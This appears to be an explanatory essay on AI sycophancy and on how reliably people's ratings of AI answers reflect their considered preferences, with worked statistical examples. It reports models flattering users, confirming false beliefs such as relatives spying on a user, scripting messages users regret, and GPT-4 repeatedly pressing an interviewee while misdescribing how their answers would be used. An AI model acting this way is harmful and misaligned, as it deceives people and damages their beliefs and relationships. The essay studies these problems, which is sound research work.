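Other evidence suggests that users don't always reward flattery, and that flattery doesn't always mislead them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 people made choices such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions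 ended up closer together than people who decided alone, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Of 249 experts, 82% had predicted they would move further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its flattery. Regular AI users converged more than others did, which fits this explanation. The more sycophantic chatbot gave supporting arguments 77% of the time and produced no clear convergence. Participants found it slightly less useful than the ordinary one.

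These results look contradictory, but the experiments tested different choices:

| Experiment | Subject of the conversation | Alternative to the sycophantic AI | Immediate approval of the sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Conflicts with other people | An AI that criticised the user | Higher: 9 to 15% better quality |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | A neutral AI and a challenging AI | Higher: 54.6% of 500 people chose it after trying all three |
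| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | An ordinary, somewhat sycophantic AI | Slightly lower: 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale |

People may want only a limited amount of agreement, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary assistants may already agree about as much as users like. People probably also care more about being told they are right in a quarrel than in a stock forecast. If so, immediate ratings will be least reliable for personal advice.

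Recent models still show the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models, including those behind the main chat products in September 2026, and all of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no trend since 2024. Developers report more progress on other measures. Anthropic found that its model Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites the company's scores for two later models, 1.77 for Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

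Sycophancy also varies by topic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that its assistant Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. All these figures measure models' behavior, so they don't show what users think of it afterwards.

### Approval and regret on Claude.ai

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of regret in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and labelled the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of common patterns. On a test set, more than 95% of the labels were within one severity level of a human's label.

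The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. In reality distortion, the user comes to believe something false. In value judgment distortion, the user adopts a view of what is right or important that doesn't reflect their own values. In action distortion, the user does something that conflicts with those values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured a conversation's potential to cause distortion. They separately recorded signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

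Severe potential was rare, but moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with below 1% for software development. Claude led people into false beliefs more often by confirming suspicions when users asked it to than by inventing facts, which it seldom did.

To compare these patterns with approval, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations:

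| Distortion | Example | Severe potential in the 1.5 million conversations | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms that a user's relatives are spying on them | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | Claude declares a partner toxic and tells the user to leave | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
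| Action | Claude writes a message to an ex-partner and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

The last row is the clearest case of users approving of a response and later regretting it. Users liked getting a complete script, but some who sent one to a partner or relative came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with such signs of regret received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average.

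This comparison doesn't measure how often people change their minds. The lower ratings are partly built into the method, because regret was one of the signs the AI labeller looked for, and someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The comparison is also between different conversations, usually with different people, so it contains no paired judgments. The value judgment result may rest on few cases, because the researchers found no signs of that distortion actually happening in the main sample of 1.5 million.

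The figures probably miss most regret. A user who sends a message on Monday and regrets it on Thursday has little reason to reopen the conversation and tell Claude. A user who does complain may do so in a new conversation, which the researchers could not link to the first.

### Errors that never produce regret

Most troublingly, users who adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. One group of about 50 cases included people who came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, sometimes against them. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. They lost money, damaged their health or got into legal trouble, and most of them continued to believe in the conspiracies.

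Someone who regrets sending a message can compare it with what they would have said themselves, but a person with a false belief uses that belief to judge the conversation. If I am convinced that my relatives are spying on me, I will think the assistant that confirmed it gave me the best answer I ever had. Another week of thought may only give me time to collect more evidence, and I may take it as proof when my relatives stop calling.

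A developer who waits for people to complain would therefore correct some of the bad scripts but continue to reward the false beliefs. In the main sample, about 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs of distorted actions. The errors that users didn't recognise were therefore more common, at least among those that could be detected in the conversations. Correcting them requires information from outside the conversation.

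The method also partly produces this result, because it counted grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of a false belief. The labeller judged beliefs from the transcript alone, and may have wrongly labelled a few users' well-founded fears of being stalked as false beliefs.

### What the ratings can't show

Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who ask an assistant to take their side may give high ratings whatever it replies. The higher ratings appeared across all subject areas, so the popularity of personal conversations doesn't fully explain them, but people who seek approval may still differ from others who discuss the same subject. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user may press thumbs-up for twenty useful replies and barely notice the one that misled them.

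Few users rate conversations, and Anthropic cautions that those who do may be unusual. It expects the rated sample to contain too many conversations that were either very helpful or very bad. Potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, but this could reflect changes in the models, in what people discuss, or in who leaves a rating.

### Whether reward models learn the same preference

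A reward model trained on human judgments might learn to favour answers that users like and later regret. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts, which they chose from 3,600 because they were especially likely to draw out distorting answers. In one type of prompt, a user asks Claude to settle a moral question. A distorting answer would give a verdict, and a better one might ask what the user values.

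Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and another model labelled the distorting ones. The researchers then used a standard reward model, trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the highest-scoring answer from groups of up to 32. The reward model's scores have more influence on which answer is selected when the group is larger, so if it scored distorting answers higher, their share of the selected answers should rise with group size.

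The share hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, because the preference visible in users' thumbs-up ratings did not fully carry over to the reward model. This may be because developers train such models on more than raw user approval. In the GPT-4o update, by contrast, OpenAI had used the thumbs data as a separate reward signal.

But a reward model that is neutral about distortion doesn't correct it either. The researchers compared the standard reward model with an artificial selector that avoided distorting answers whenever it could, and the reward model avoided them far less often. An average that shows no overall preference can also hide errors, since the reward model may have favoured distortion on some prompts and avoided it on others.

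The test was rough. The labelling model sometimes treated two answers differently, even though they gave identical advice, because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Picking the best of 32 answers also changes a model's behaviour much less than a full training run can, so a slight preference for distortion could have gone unnoticed in this test and still matter in training.

### Asking the same person twice

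Researchers can avoid many of these problems by asking users directly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, asked people over several sessions whether they regretted what they had shared or decided. Personalisation made no significant difference to how much regret they reported, though people may have had regrets with or without it.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues, 2026) collected two ratings of the same conversation from the same person. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. When they later opened an email on a similar subject, the extension showed them the old conversation and asked them to rate it again. The second rating came 44 hours after the first on average, and 71 conversations received both ratings.

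Most ratings that changed went down. Trust changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of them. Clarity fell in 29 and never rose, while relevance fell in 36 and rose in 18. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them pointed out that the policy no longer existed. Another participant consulted several research papers and then raised their ratings.

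The statistics are weak, though. Only the fall in trust was significant (p = 0.045), and across tests of five qualities, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 21% of the time if the tests are independent. The 29 falls in clarity did not reach significance, although they would be overwhelming evidence if they were independent of each other. This suggests that they came from just a few of the eight people.

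About 69% of the conversations concerned homework, so the study provides little evidence about personal advice, where other researchers found the most sycophancy. The second rating also didn't always follow a real consequence, because the extension only detected an email on a related subject. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more wary of the chatbots' praise. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no comparison group that rated the answers again but learned nothing new, so they can't tell how much of the change came from better information and how much from being asked.

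## Asking people to judge again after thinking

To find out whether reflection changes people's judgments, developers need a control group, which Gebreegziabher and colleagues lacked. Everyone would judge the same answers twice, but only some people would get help thinking in between. If those people change their minds more often than the others, or in a different direction, the help is probably the reason.

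### Collecting the two judgments

Suppose a developer wants paired judgments from founders who have each received a flattering and a frank review of their business plan. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the cases before anyone rates them. If the developer returns only to founders who chose the flattering review, every change of mind will favour the frank one, even if the founders are picking at random.
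2. Take the immediate rating in the way the assistant normally collects it. Leave out questions about reasons or confidence, which might start people reflecting early.
3. Divide the founders at random into two groups and give one group a single aid to reflection, such as a list of criticisms of each review. If those founders also get an extra week, nobody can tell whether the criticisms or the week changed their minds.
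4. Give the control group something else to do for the same length of time.
5. Hide the immediate ratings and shuffle the order of the reviews. Founders who see their earlier choice may repeat it to look consistent, or change it to look thoughtful.
6. Ask both groups the original question again, in the same words.

The wording of the question matters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that changing only the question changed which of two drives people preferred in a simple driving game, at least in some versions of their experiment.

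Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, followed much of this procedure with political opinions. They had 1,173 Americans read a neutral briefing on a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rate their support for it on a seven-point scale. Each participant then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their view, writing answers to similar questions alone, or watching an unrelated video. Afterward, they all rated their support again.

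After using the chatbot, 30.1% of people changed their rating, compared with 23.0% after writing and 17.4% after watching the video. Judging by the video group, more than half of the changes in the chatbot group would probably have happened anyway, so the chatbot accounts for about 13 percentage points. All the participants then discussed the policy in groups of three, and by the end the three conditions had moved about equally far from their original ratings. The chatbot may therefore have produced changes that a conversation with other people would have produced later.

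### Testing whether the changes lean one way

Suppose 1,000 founders each judge one pair of reviews, read criticisms of both, and judge again:

| Immediate rating | Frank on the second judgment | Flattering on the second judgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 450 | 40 | 490 |
| Flattering | 110 | 400 | 510 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 founders who reversed, 110 moved away from the flattering review and 40 moved towards it. If chance alone caused the reversals, with equal noise in both rounds, about 75 should go each way, however lopsided people's preferences are. For example, a founder who picks the flattering review 80% of the time in each round has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of switching from the flattering review to the frank one, and the same chance of switching the other way.

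McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far the reversals depart from an even split. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(110 - 40)² / 150 = 4,900 / 150 ≈ 32.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 32.7 less than one time in a million, so the founders' judgments shifted in one direction.

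Gebreegziabher and colleagues used a simpler index, which subtracts the number of downward changes from the number of upward ones and divides by their total. Trust scored -0.60 in their study, and approval of the flattering review scores -0.47 here. The index doesn't account for how many changes there were. With only 4 upward changes and 11 downward, it would still be -0.47, but McNemar's statistic would be only 3.3, which chance could explain.

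A shift in one direction doesn't show that the second judgment is better. The table might have looked the same if the developer had given founders a list of invented faults in the flattering review. Trusting the second judgment requires other evidence, such as a check of whether the founders who switched had now noticed what the plan required customers to pay.

The test doesn't even prove that the immediate ratings leaned towards flattery. Suppose instead that 700 of 1,000 founders prefer frankness and 300 prefer flattery, and that 20% of each group misclick the first time but nobody does the second time. Then 140 founders move to the frank review and 60 to the flattering one. McNemar's test gives 32.0, nearly the same as before, even though both groups misclicked at the same rate. The majority in the table did change sides, from 51% for flattery to 56% for frankness, which hints at a real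 lean because random misclicks alone shouldn't cause that. But 51% of 1,000 founders is too narrow a majority to be sure.

The control group is a better comparison than an assumed even split, because people's inconsistencies can lean one way even without any aid, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found for ratings of harm. Suppose 1,000 founders in the control group produce 100 reversals, 55 away from flattery and 45 towards it. The net shift away from flattery is 10 founders, compared with 70 in the aided group. The criticisms then account for a shift of about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9.

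The developer should also compare the total number of reversals, because changes in opposite directions can cancel. In two studies that the economist Kessler cites, deliberation made generous people more selfish and selfish people more generous. If criticisms led 200 founders to switch in each direction, McNemar's test statistic would be zero even though 40% of the founders had changed their minds.

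All these calculations assume that each comparison comes from a different founder. If 50 founders judged 20 pairs each, a few founders who often change their minds could produce the whole shift, so the developer would need a method that groups the answers by person.

### Telling people that they are training an AI

A developer might hope to avoid this trouble by telling people that their ratings will train an AI, so that they think harder the first time. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) studied this situation in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, using three experiments with the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

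Participants decided which offers to accept. Some knew that their decisions would train an AI to respond, in a later session, to proposals from themselves or from other participants. The people training the AI rejected unfair offers. Someone who planned ahead could have accepted them, to earn money immediately and train the AI to accept their own unfair offers later. Treiman and colleagues concluded that the people training the AI were more inclined to rely on intuition than on deliberation.

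Rejecting an unfair offer may still be a considered choice. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) note that most researchers interpret it as a preference for fair treatment, and people might willingly pay to teach an AI fairness. The WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five earlier experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool in which people who thought they were training an AI sought a fair share more often, even when it cost them money. But *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* cites evidence that people accept more unfair offers when they aim to stay calm or reappraise their emotions, so anger probably explains some rejections.

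Knowing that their answers will be used in training can change people's choices without making them think more carefully. The developer should therefore tell both groups the same thing about how their answers will be used, and rely on some other aid to make people reflect.

### Delay and more time

The simplest aid is to wait. A founder who was elated or tired at first may be neither a few days later, and may have forgotten the original choice. But people's answers also drift while they wait. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people chose between the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden and no aid. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

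People also forget why they asked the question. Participants in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues had to reconstruct what they had asked, which parts of the answer they had used and what happened next. The developer should therefore show the founder the original request along with both reviews. If the founder learns something new about the business during the wait, they will be judging with new information as well as judging more calmly.

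More time within one sitting may help people look past an answer's presentation. *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* reports that presenting gambles as gains or losses affected people's choices more when they were under time pressure, including when real money was at stake. A founder in a hurry may likewise respond more to a review's cheerful tone than to its content.

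People given time to think don't necessarily look for weaknesses in their own view. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who reflected alone in writing ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than those who watched the video. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, but it fits a theory that people reasoning alone mostly find arguments for what they already believe.

The reasons people give after thinking can also mislead developers. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the factors people thought determined when they wanted AI help with the factors that predicted their choices. People ranked urgency first, but it had almost no correlation with their choices. The effort a task required was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of about 0.6. A founder who changes which review they prefer may be just as mistaken about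 why.

### Criticisms of the answer

Some flaws are hard to find however long a person looks. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to write criticisms of summaries. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people without them. The researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a known flaw, and the criticisms helped others find that flaw 50% more often.

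Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) extended the approach to computer code. Researchers inserted bugs into code and compared a model called CriticGPT with the contractors who reviewed code for ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught many more bugs, even though the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. Some contractors lacked the specialist knowledge the tasks required, so more time alone might not have helped them.

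These experiments provide stronger evidence that judgments improved than a count of reversals can, because the researchers had planted the flaws and could check whether people found them. A developer could do the same with business plans by inserting a false price into some of the reviews. This would show whether the criticisms help founders notice factual errors, but not how much encouragement a founder should want.

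The way criticisms are presented can also change people's minds. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and then saw an AI's suggestion. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 42.9% of the time. Compared with no explanation, a bar chart of the AI's reasons multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9, and a text description multiplied them by 6.5. Other ways of presenting the same content had no significant effect. The developer should therefore present criticisms of both reviews in the same format and at similar length, because founders may otherwise abandon a review just because the list of criticisms beside it looks more impressive.

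### A guided dialogue

A founder may not be clear about what makes a review good. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps people work out such standards in conversation. They tested it with 21 people who judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully. The character moved around a grid of four orchards, each with a different owner, and collected apples or rubbish.

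Participants explained their verdicts on a few varied examples. A language model then guessed what they were looking for and suggested other things they might consider. An earlier and longer account, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), gives the example of someone who seems to care whether the character stays in its own orchard. The system asks whether it also matters if the character picks up rubbish or steals apples. Participants could then revise their explanations, and the system asked about an example that was hard for it to classify.

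Participants next labelled 50 examples, and a language model given their dialogue predicted their labels on examples it hadn't been shown. It was right 68% of the time, after adjusting for the unequal numbers of respectful and disrespectful examples. A model given only people's explanations of individual examples was right 59% of the time. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident, and the scores were 65% with the dialogue and 53% with only the explanations.

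The dialogue didn't always beat ordinary training. Small neural networks that learned from 30 labels per person reached 59% in the farming game but 79% in the driving dilemmas. The dialogue seems most useful when people mean different things by the same word and the developer has few examples from each person.

These studies don't show whether people's judgments changed, because participants gave all their labels after the dialogue. Several participants said the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. The dialogue may therefore have shaped their labels, which would give the model that read it an advantage over the model that didn't. But only 7 of the 21 people in the farming study and 1 of the 9 in the driving study went back to revise their explanations, so much of the gain may have come from helping people express views they already held. A developer could test whether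 the dialogue changes people's judgments by having them label half the examples both before and after it.

### Questions about the values behind a choice

An interviewer can also ask what the person cares about, rather than which of two answers they prefer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with 500 people representative of the US population in age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one difficult request to ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's question about abortion or a parent's question about a son who wouldn't do his homework. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed them about what a good reply should consider. It asked about choices in their own lives and people they admired, then wrote a "values card" that listed what they attended to.

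Participants next compared other people's values. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. One story described someone who relied on discipline until they were exhausted, then discovered that curiosity about astronomy kept them going without effort. If most participants agreed that the change was wise, the researchers drew an arrow from discipline to curiosity. The resulting "moral graph" contained 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, which gives a value more credit when participants judged it wiser than other highly ranked values.

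89% of participants thought their own value's position was fair when they saw where it had ended up. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two exercises in which 300 people voted on written statements about how a chatbot should behave. Participants in the moral graph study gave their process higher scores on all the relevant questions, including whether it captured what they cared about.

High satisfaction doesn't show that the interviews improved anyone's judgment. Participants didn't rate AI answers before and after the interview, so nobody knows whether it would have changed their ratings. The stories also presented every change as progress, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A study could check this by showing half the participants the reverse story, about a curious person who never finished anything until they learned discipline. If both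 groups found the change in their story wise, the storytelling would probably explain more of the result than the values did.

For each aid, the control group needs a task that takes similar effort without the feature the developer wants to test:

| Aid | Error it might correct | What the control group does |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A passing mood | Judges again on the same day |
| More time | A missed detail | Rereads both reviews within the original time limit |
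| Criticisms | A flaw that is hard to spot | Reads neutral descriptions of both reviews |
| Guided dialogue | An unclear standard | Talks to the chatbot about another subject |
| Questions about values | A choice that conflicts with the founder's aims | Answers questions about an unrelated decision |

### Cost and dropout

Fifteen minutes of reflection for each of 1,000 founders takes 250 hours, which costs $5,000 at the $20 an hour that Li and colleagues paid. A control group of the same size doubles the cost. That is affordable for a sample, but 300,000 aided judgments would cost $1.5 million in pay alone. Reflection is also tiring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues successfully trained people to judge drives by a particular standard, but the training had no effect when they had to apply it in a new setting, possibly because the task tired them.

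Some people won't return for the second judgment. Li and colleagues lost a fifth of the 1,465 people they recruited, though in similar proportions across the three conditions. Gebreegziabher and colleagues obtained second ratings for fewer than half of the 182 conversations they recorded.

Dropout distorts the result if the people who leave would have answered differently from those who stay. Founders who resent criticism may be the most likely both to leave and to prefer flattery. Suppose another 250 founders had begun the worked example but never gave a second judgment. If 70 more of them would have moved towards flattery than away from it, the overall shift away from flattery would disappear. The developer can report this margin of 70, compare the immediate ratings of those who left and those who stayed, and pay people for finishing, whatever they answer.

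### Pressure to give the expected answer

People who have just spent fifteen minutes reflecting may feel they ought to have changed their minds. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' software asked users whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may have suggested that they should. Neutral wording helps, and so does telling people at the start that keeping the same answer is fine.

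An AI interviewer can pressure people by repeating a request. In one of the interviews that Klingefjord and colleagues published, GPT-4 summarised a Christian participant's views in a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this should apply only to Christians. GPT-4 replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and asked again. In fact, the researchers were collecting values to shape a model's behaviour in general. The participant refused again. After a third request, they agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked them and ended the interview. The finished card alone wouldn't show a developer that the participant had agreed reluctantly and with a condition.

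The developer can test for this pressure by randomly assigning founders to see criticisms of either the flattering review or the frank one. If each group turns against the review it saw criticised, the founders are probably following the developer's lead. If both groups move towards the frank review, pressure is a less likely explanation.

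## Checking whether a rating expresses a settled preference

A founder who chooses the flattering review on Monday and the frank one a week later may have changed their mind, misread one of the reviews, or had no settled preference on either day. Comparing the direction of reversals with a control group can show that reflection changed a group's judgments, but not which individual judgments are reliable. To work that out, developers need to know how often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed.

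### How much disagreement is noise

Suppose founders judge the same two reviews twice, with no aid to reflection, and repeat their own choice 80% of the time. Suppose also that each founder has a real preference, picks the other review by mistake with probability e each time, and is no likelier to make a second mistake after a first. Founders contradict themselves when exactly one of the two choices is a mistake:

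2e(1 - e) = 0.20, which gives e = (1 - √0.6)/2 ≈ 0.11

So about 11% of judgments are mistakes. If considered judgments contain as many, about 20% of them will differ from the immediate ratings even though nobody has changed their mind. A developer who treats those differences as corrections will train the model on misclicks.

The same 20% disagreement could also include real changes of mind. If reflection removed every mistake from the considered judgments, mistakes in the immediate ratings would explain only about half of the disagreement, and roughly 11% of founders would have changed their minds. Asking for the considered judgment twice helps distinguish these cases, because judgments without mistakes would always match.

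Mistakes can also hide changes of mind. Suppose 30% of considered judgments differed from the immediate ratings, and 11% of each were mistakes. About 17% of founders would then have changed their minds, not the 10% you would get by simple subtraction.

Real retests can be noisier than this. The 68% agreement after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies that each judgment erred 20% of the time, though with only 75 comparisons the true rate could easily be between 12% and 31%. People repeated their "slightly better" judgments so rarely that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons. Descriptive judgments may be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then scored them again much later in the reverse order. They gave the same score for similarity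 of meaning in 19 of 24 cases.

A retest works only if people don't recognise the question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes two studies of choices between patients, in which the researchers swapped the side each patient appeared on and shuffled the facts about them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports a larger study with 1,227 people and up to five sessions. Six cases came up twice within each session and again in every other session. When people answer the same case differently within a session, the difference is mostly noise. Differences across sessions also include changes of mind, so comparing the two rates gives a rough measure of real change.

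The calculation also assumes that every founder errs equally often. Agreement would still be 80% if 60% of founders had a firm preference and never erred, while the other 40% answered at random and so repeated their first answer half the time. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because 70% of founders would give the same answer all three times in both. Asking a fourth time would distinguish them, because 6% of founders would give each answer twice if everyone erred 11% of the time, compared with 15% if 40% answered at random.

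### From no opinion to a settled preference

Answers that don't reflect a real opinion are called non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, when asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that looked almost random. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) applies this idea to AI ratings. It places ratings on a spectrum by how much they reveal about the person's values. A non-attitude reveals nothing. A constructed preference, which a person forms while answering, reveals something because the person weighs considerations they care about, but the weights depend on how the question is asked and what happens to be on their mind. A genuine preference reveals the most. It lasts, survives rewording,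 predicts the person's behavior and fits their related views, although it may still be half-formed. Ratings can also go wrong because the procedure fails, for instance when someone misreads the scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI replies, and found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed this as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it. Another person scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the reply can be seen as either balanced or evasive. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed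 preferences, 4 as failures of the procedure and 1 as a half-formed genuine preference.

These counts describe only ratings that conflicted, so they don't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. They also depend on what the researchers think a person could care about. For example, someone might find a chirpy greeting charming the first time but grating the third.

To find out where a rating belongs on the spectrum, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. Each can fail to catch a founder who has given the matter little thought:

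| Check | What changes between ratings | What conflicting answers suggest | A founder who could pass without much thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Only the date | A non-attitude | Always picks the warmer review |
| Wording | The phrasing, but not the meaning | A constructed preference | Takes "helpful" to mean "encouraging" in every version |
| Order | Which review comes first | Carelessness, or a habit of picking one side | Always picks the longer review |
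| Related cases | The business plan, but not the value at stake | No coherent view, or one still forming | Treats all criticism as rude |

A test of the wording check used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. It compared pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. One pair asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and another asked how to look for weaknesses in an app. For the reactor, 24% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, and for the app, 22% did. These differences cancelled out in the average scores for the app, which were 48 and 49, but not in those for the reactor, which were 80 and 65. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between them.

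### Consistency without consideration

A developer might remove people who rate inconsistently if their ratings contain less information. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with PluriHarms and found that removing these raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts 13 points higher for harm, out of 100, than the less consistent half. The researchers take this gap as evidence that inconsistent answers tend to be more permissive.

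I'm not convinced that the removed raters lacked real views. The analysis measured how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of the same person's scores. It didn't ask anyone the same question twice. Prompts within a theme differ, so someone who gives 10 to a question about how a school records grades and 80 to a request for pupils' personal details may be drawing a careful distinction, but they look less consistent than someone who gives 90 to everything about privacy. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore remove people who are more permissive or more discriminating, along with those who aren't paying attention.

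The headline number of flipped verdicts may combine two separate counts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters, and their detailed results list 17 flipped prompts when the panels came only from the consistent half of raters and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. Removing any half of the raters would flip some close verdicts, but the researchers give no figure for removing a random half. They also leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

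People can be consistent for reasons they don't know about. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 report by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position. A founder who always chose the review on the right would pass a retest if the reviews stayed in place but fail if they swapped sides. But careful thought can make people less consistent for a while, because a founder weighing encouragement against accuracy may switch several times before settling.

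Consistency checks are better for finding raters who answer at random. A rater who chose by tossing a coin would match their own earlier choices on 16 or more of 20 repeated items less than 1% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, and estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) supports comparing raters' answers with their own earlier answers instead of with experts' answers, especially when opinion is evenly divided, because a rater can disagree with an expert for good reasons.

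### Stress that a whole workforce shares

Consistent answers may also reflect a state, such as stress, that lasts for months. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that raters under sustained stress come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort and delay any practical suggestion. Evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain changed the ratings behind any particular model.

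If stress made people 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, only a fifth of ratings would need to come from stressed people to produce the shift considered earlier, from 50% to 53%. Shared working conditions would also make the ratings less informative. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200 would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

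If the hypothesis is right, the preference for comfort should grow with a rater's total exposure to distressing material. Models that learned from stressed raters should also be unusually comforting when users bring up grief or loneliness, but not when they ask factual questions. Researchers could look for this second pattern in public models, but to establish its cause they would need raters' work histories or a controlled experiment.

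A retest during the same shift would miss this effect, so the second judgment should come after the rater has rested. The rested judgment isn't necessarily better, because a rater who is upset may understand what an upset user wants.

### Explaining a choice one never made

Asking people to explain an earlier choice seems a natural way to find out whether they meant it. Wu tested how well people recognise the choice they are explaining. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After ten of the comparisons, they saw a new page with only one of the two answers, were told they had chosen it, and were asked why. For each participant, four of these ten pages showed the answer they had rejected.

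Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus. The page then displayed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

This doesn't mean that people sincerely adopted 91% of the swapped choices. Their reasons fitted the swapped answer in 42 cases, fitted the original choice in 69, and were too vague to fit either in 71, such as "Good response. I like it". Some participants may have remembered their choice and barely looked at the page, and nine who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the preferences were probably weak to begin with, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The swap came after the original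 choice, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary labels are wrong.

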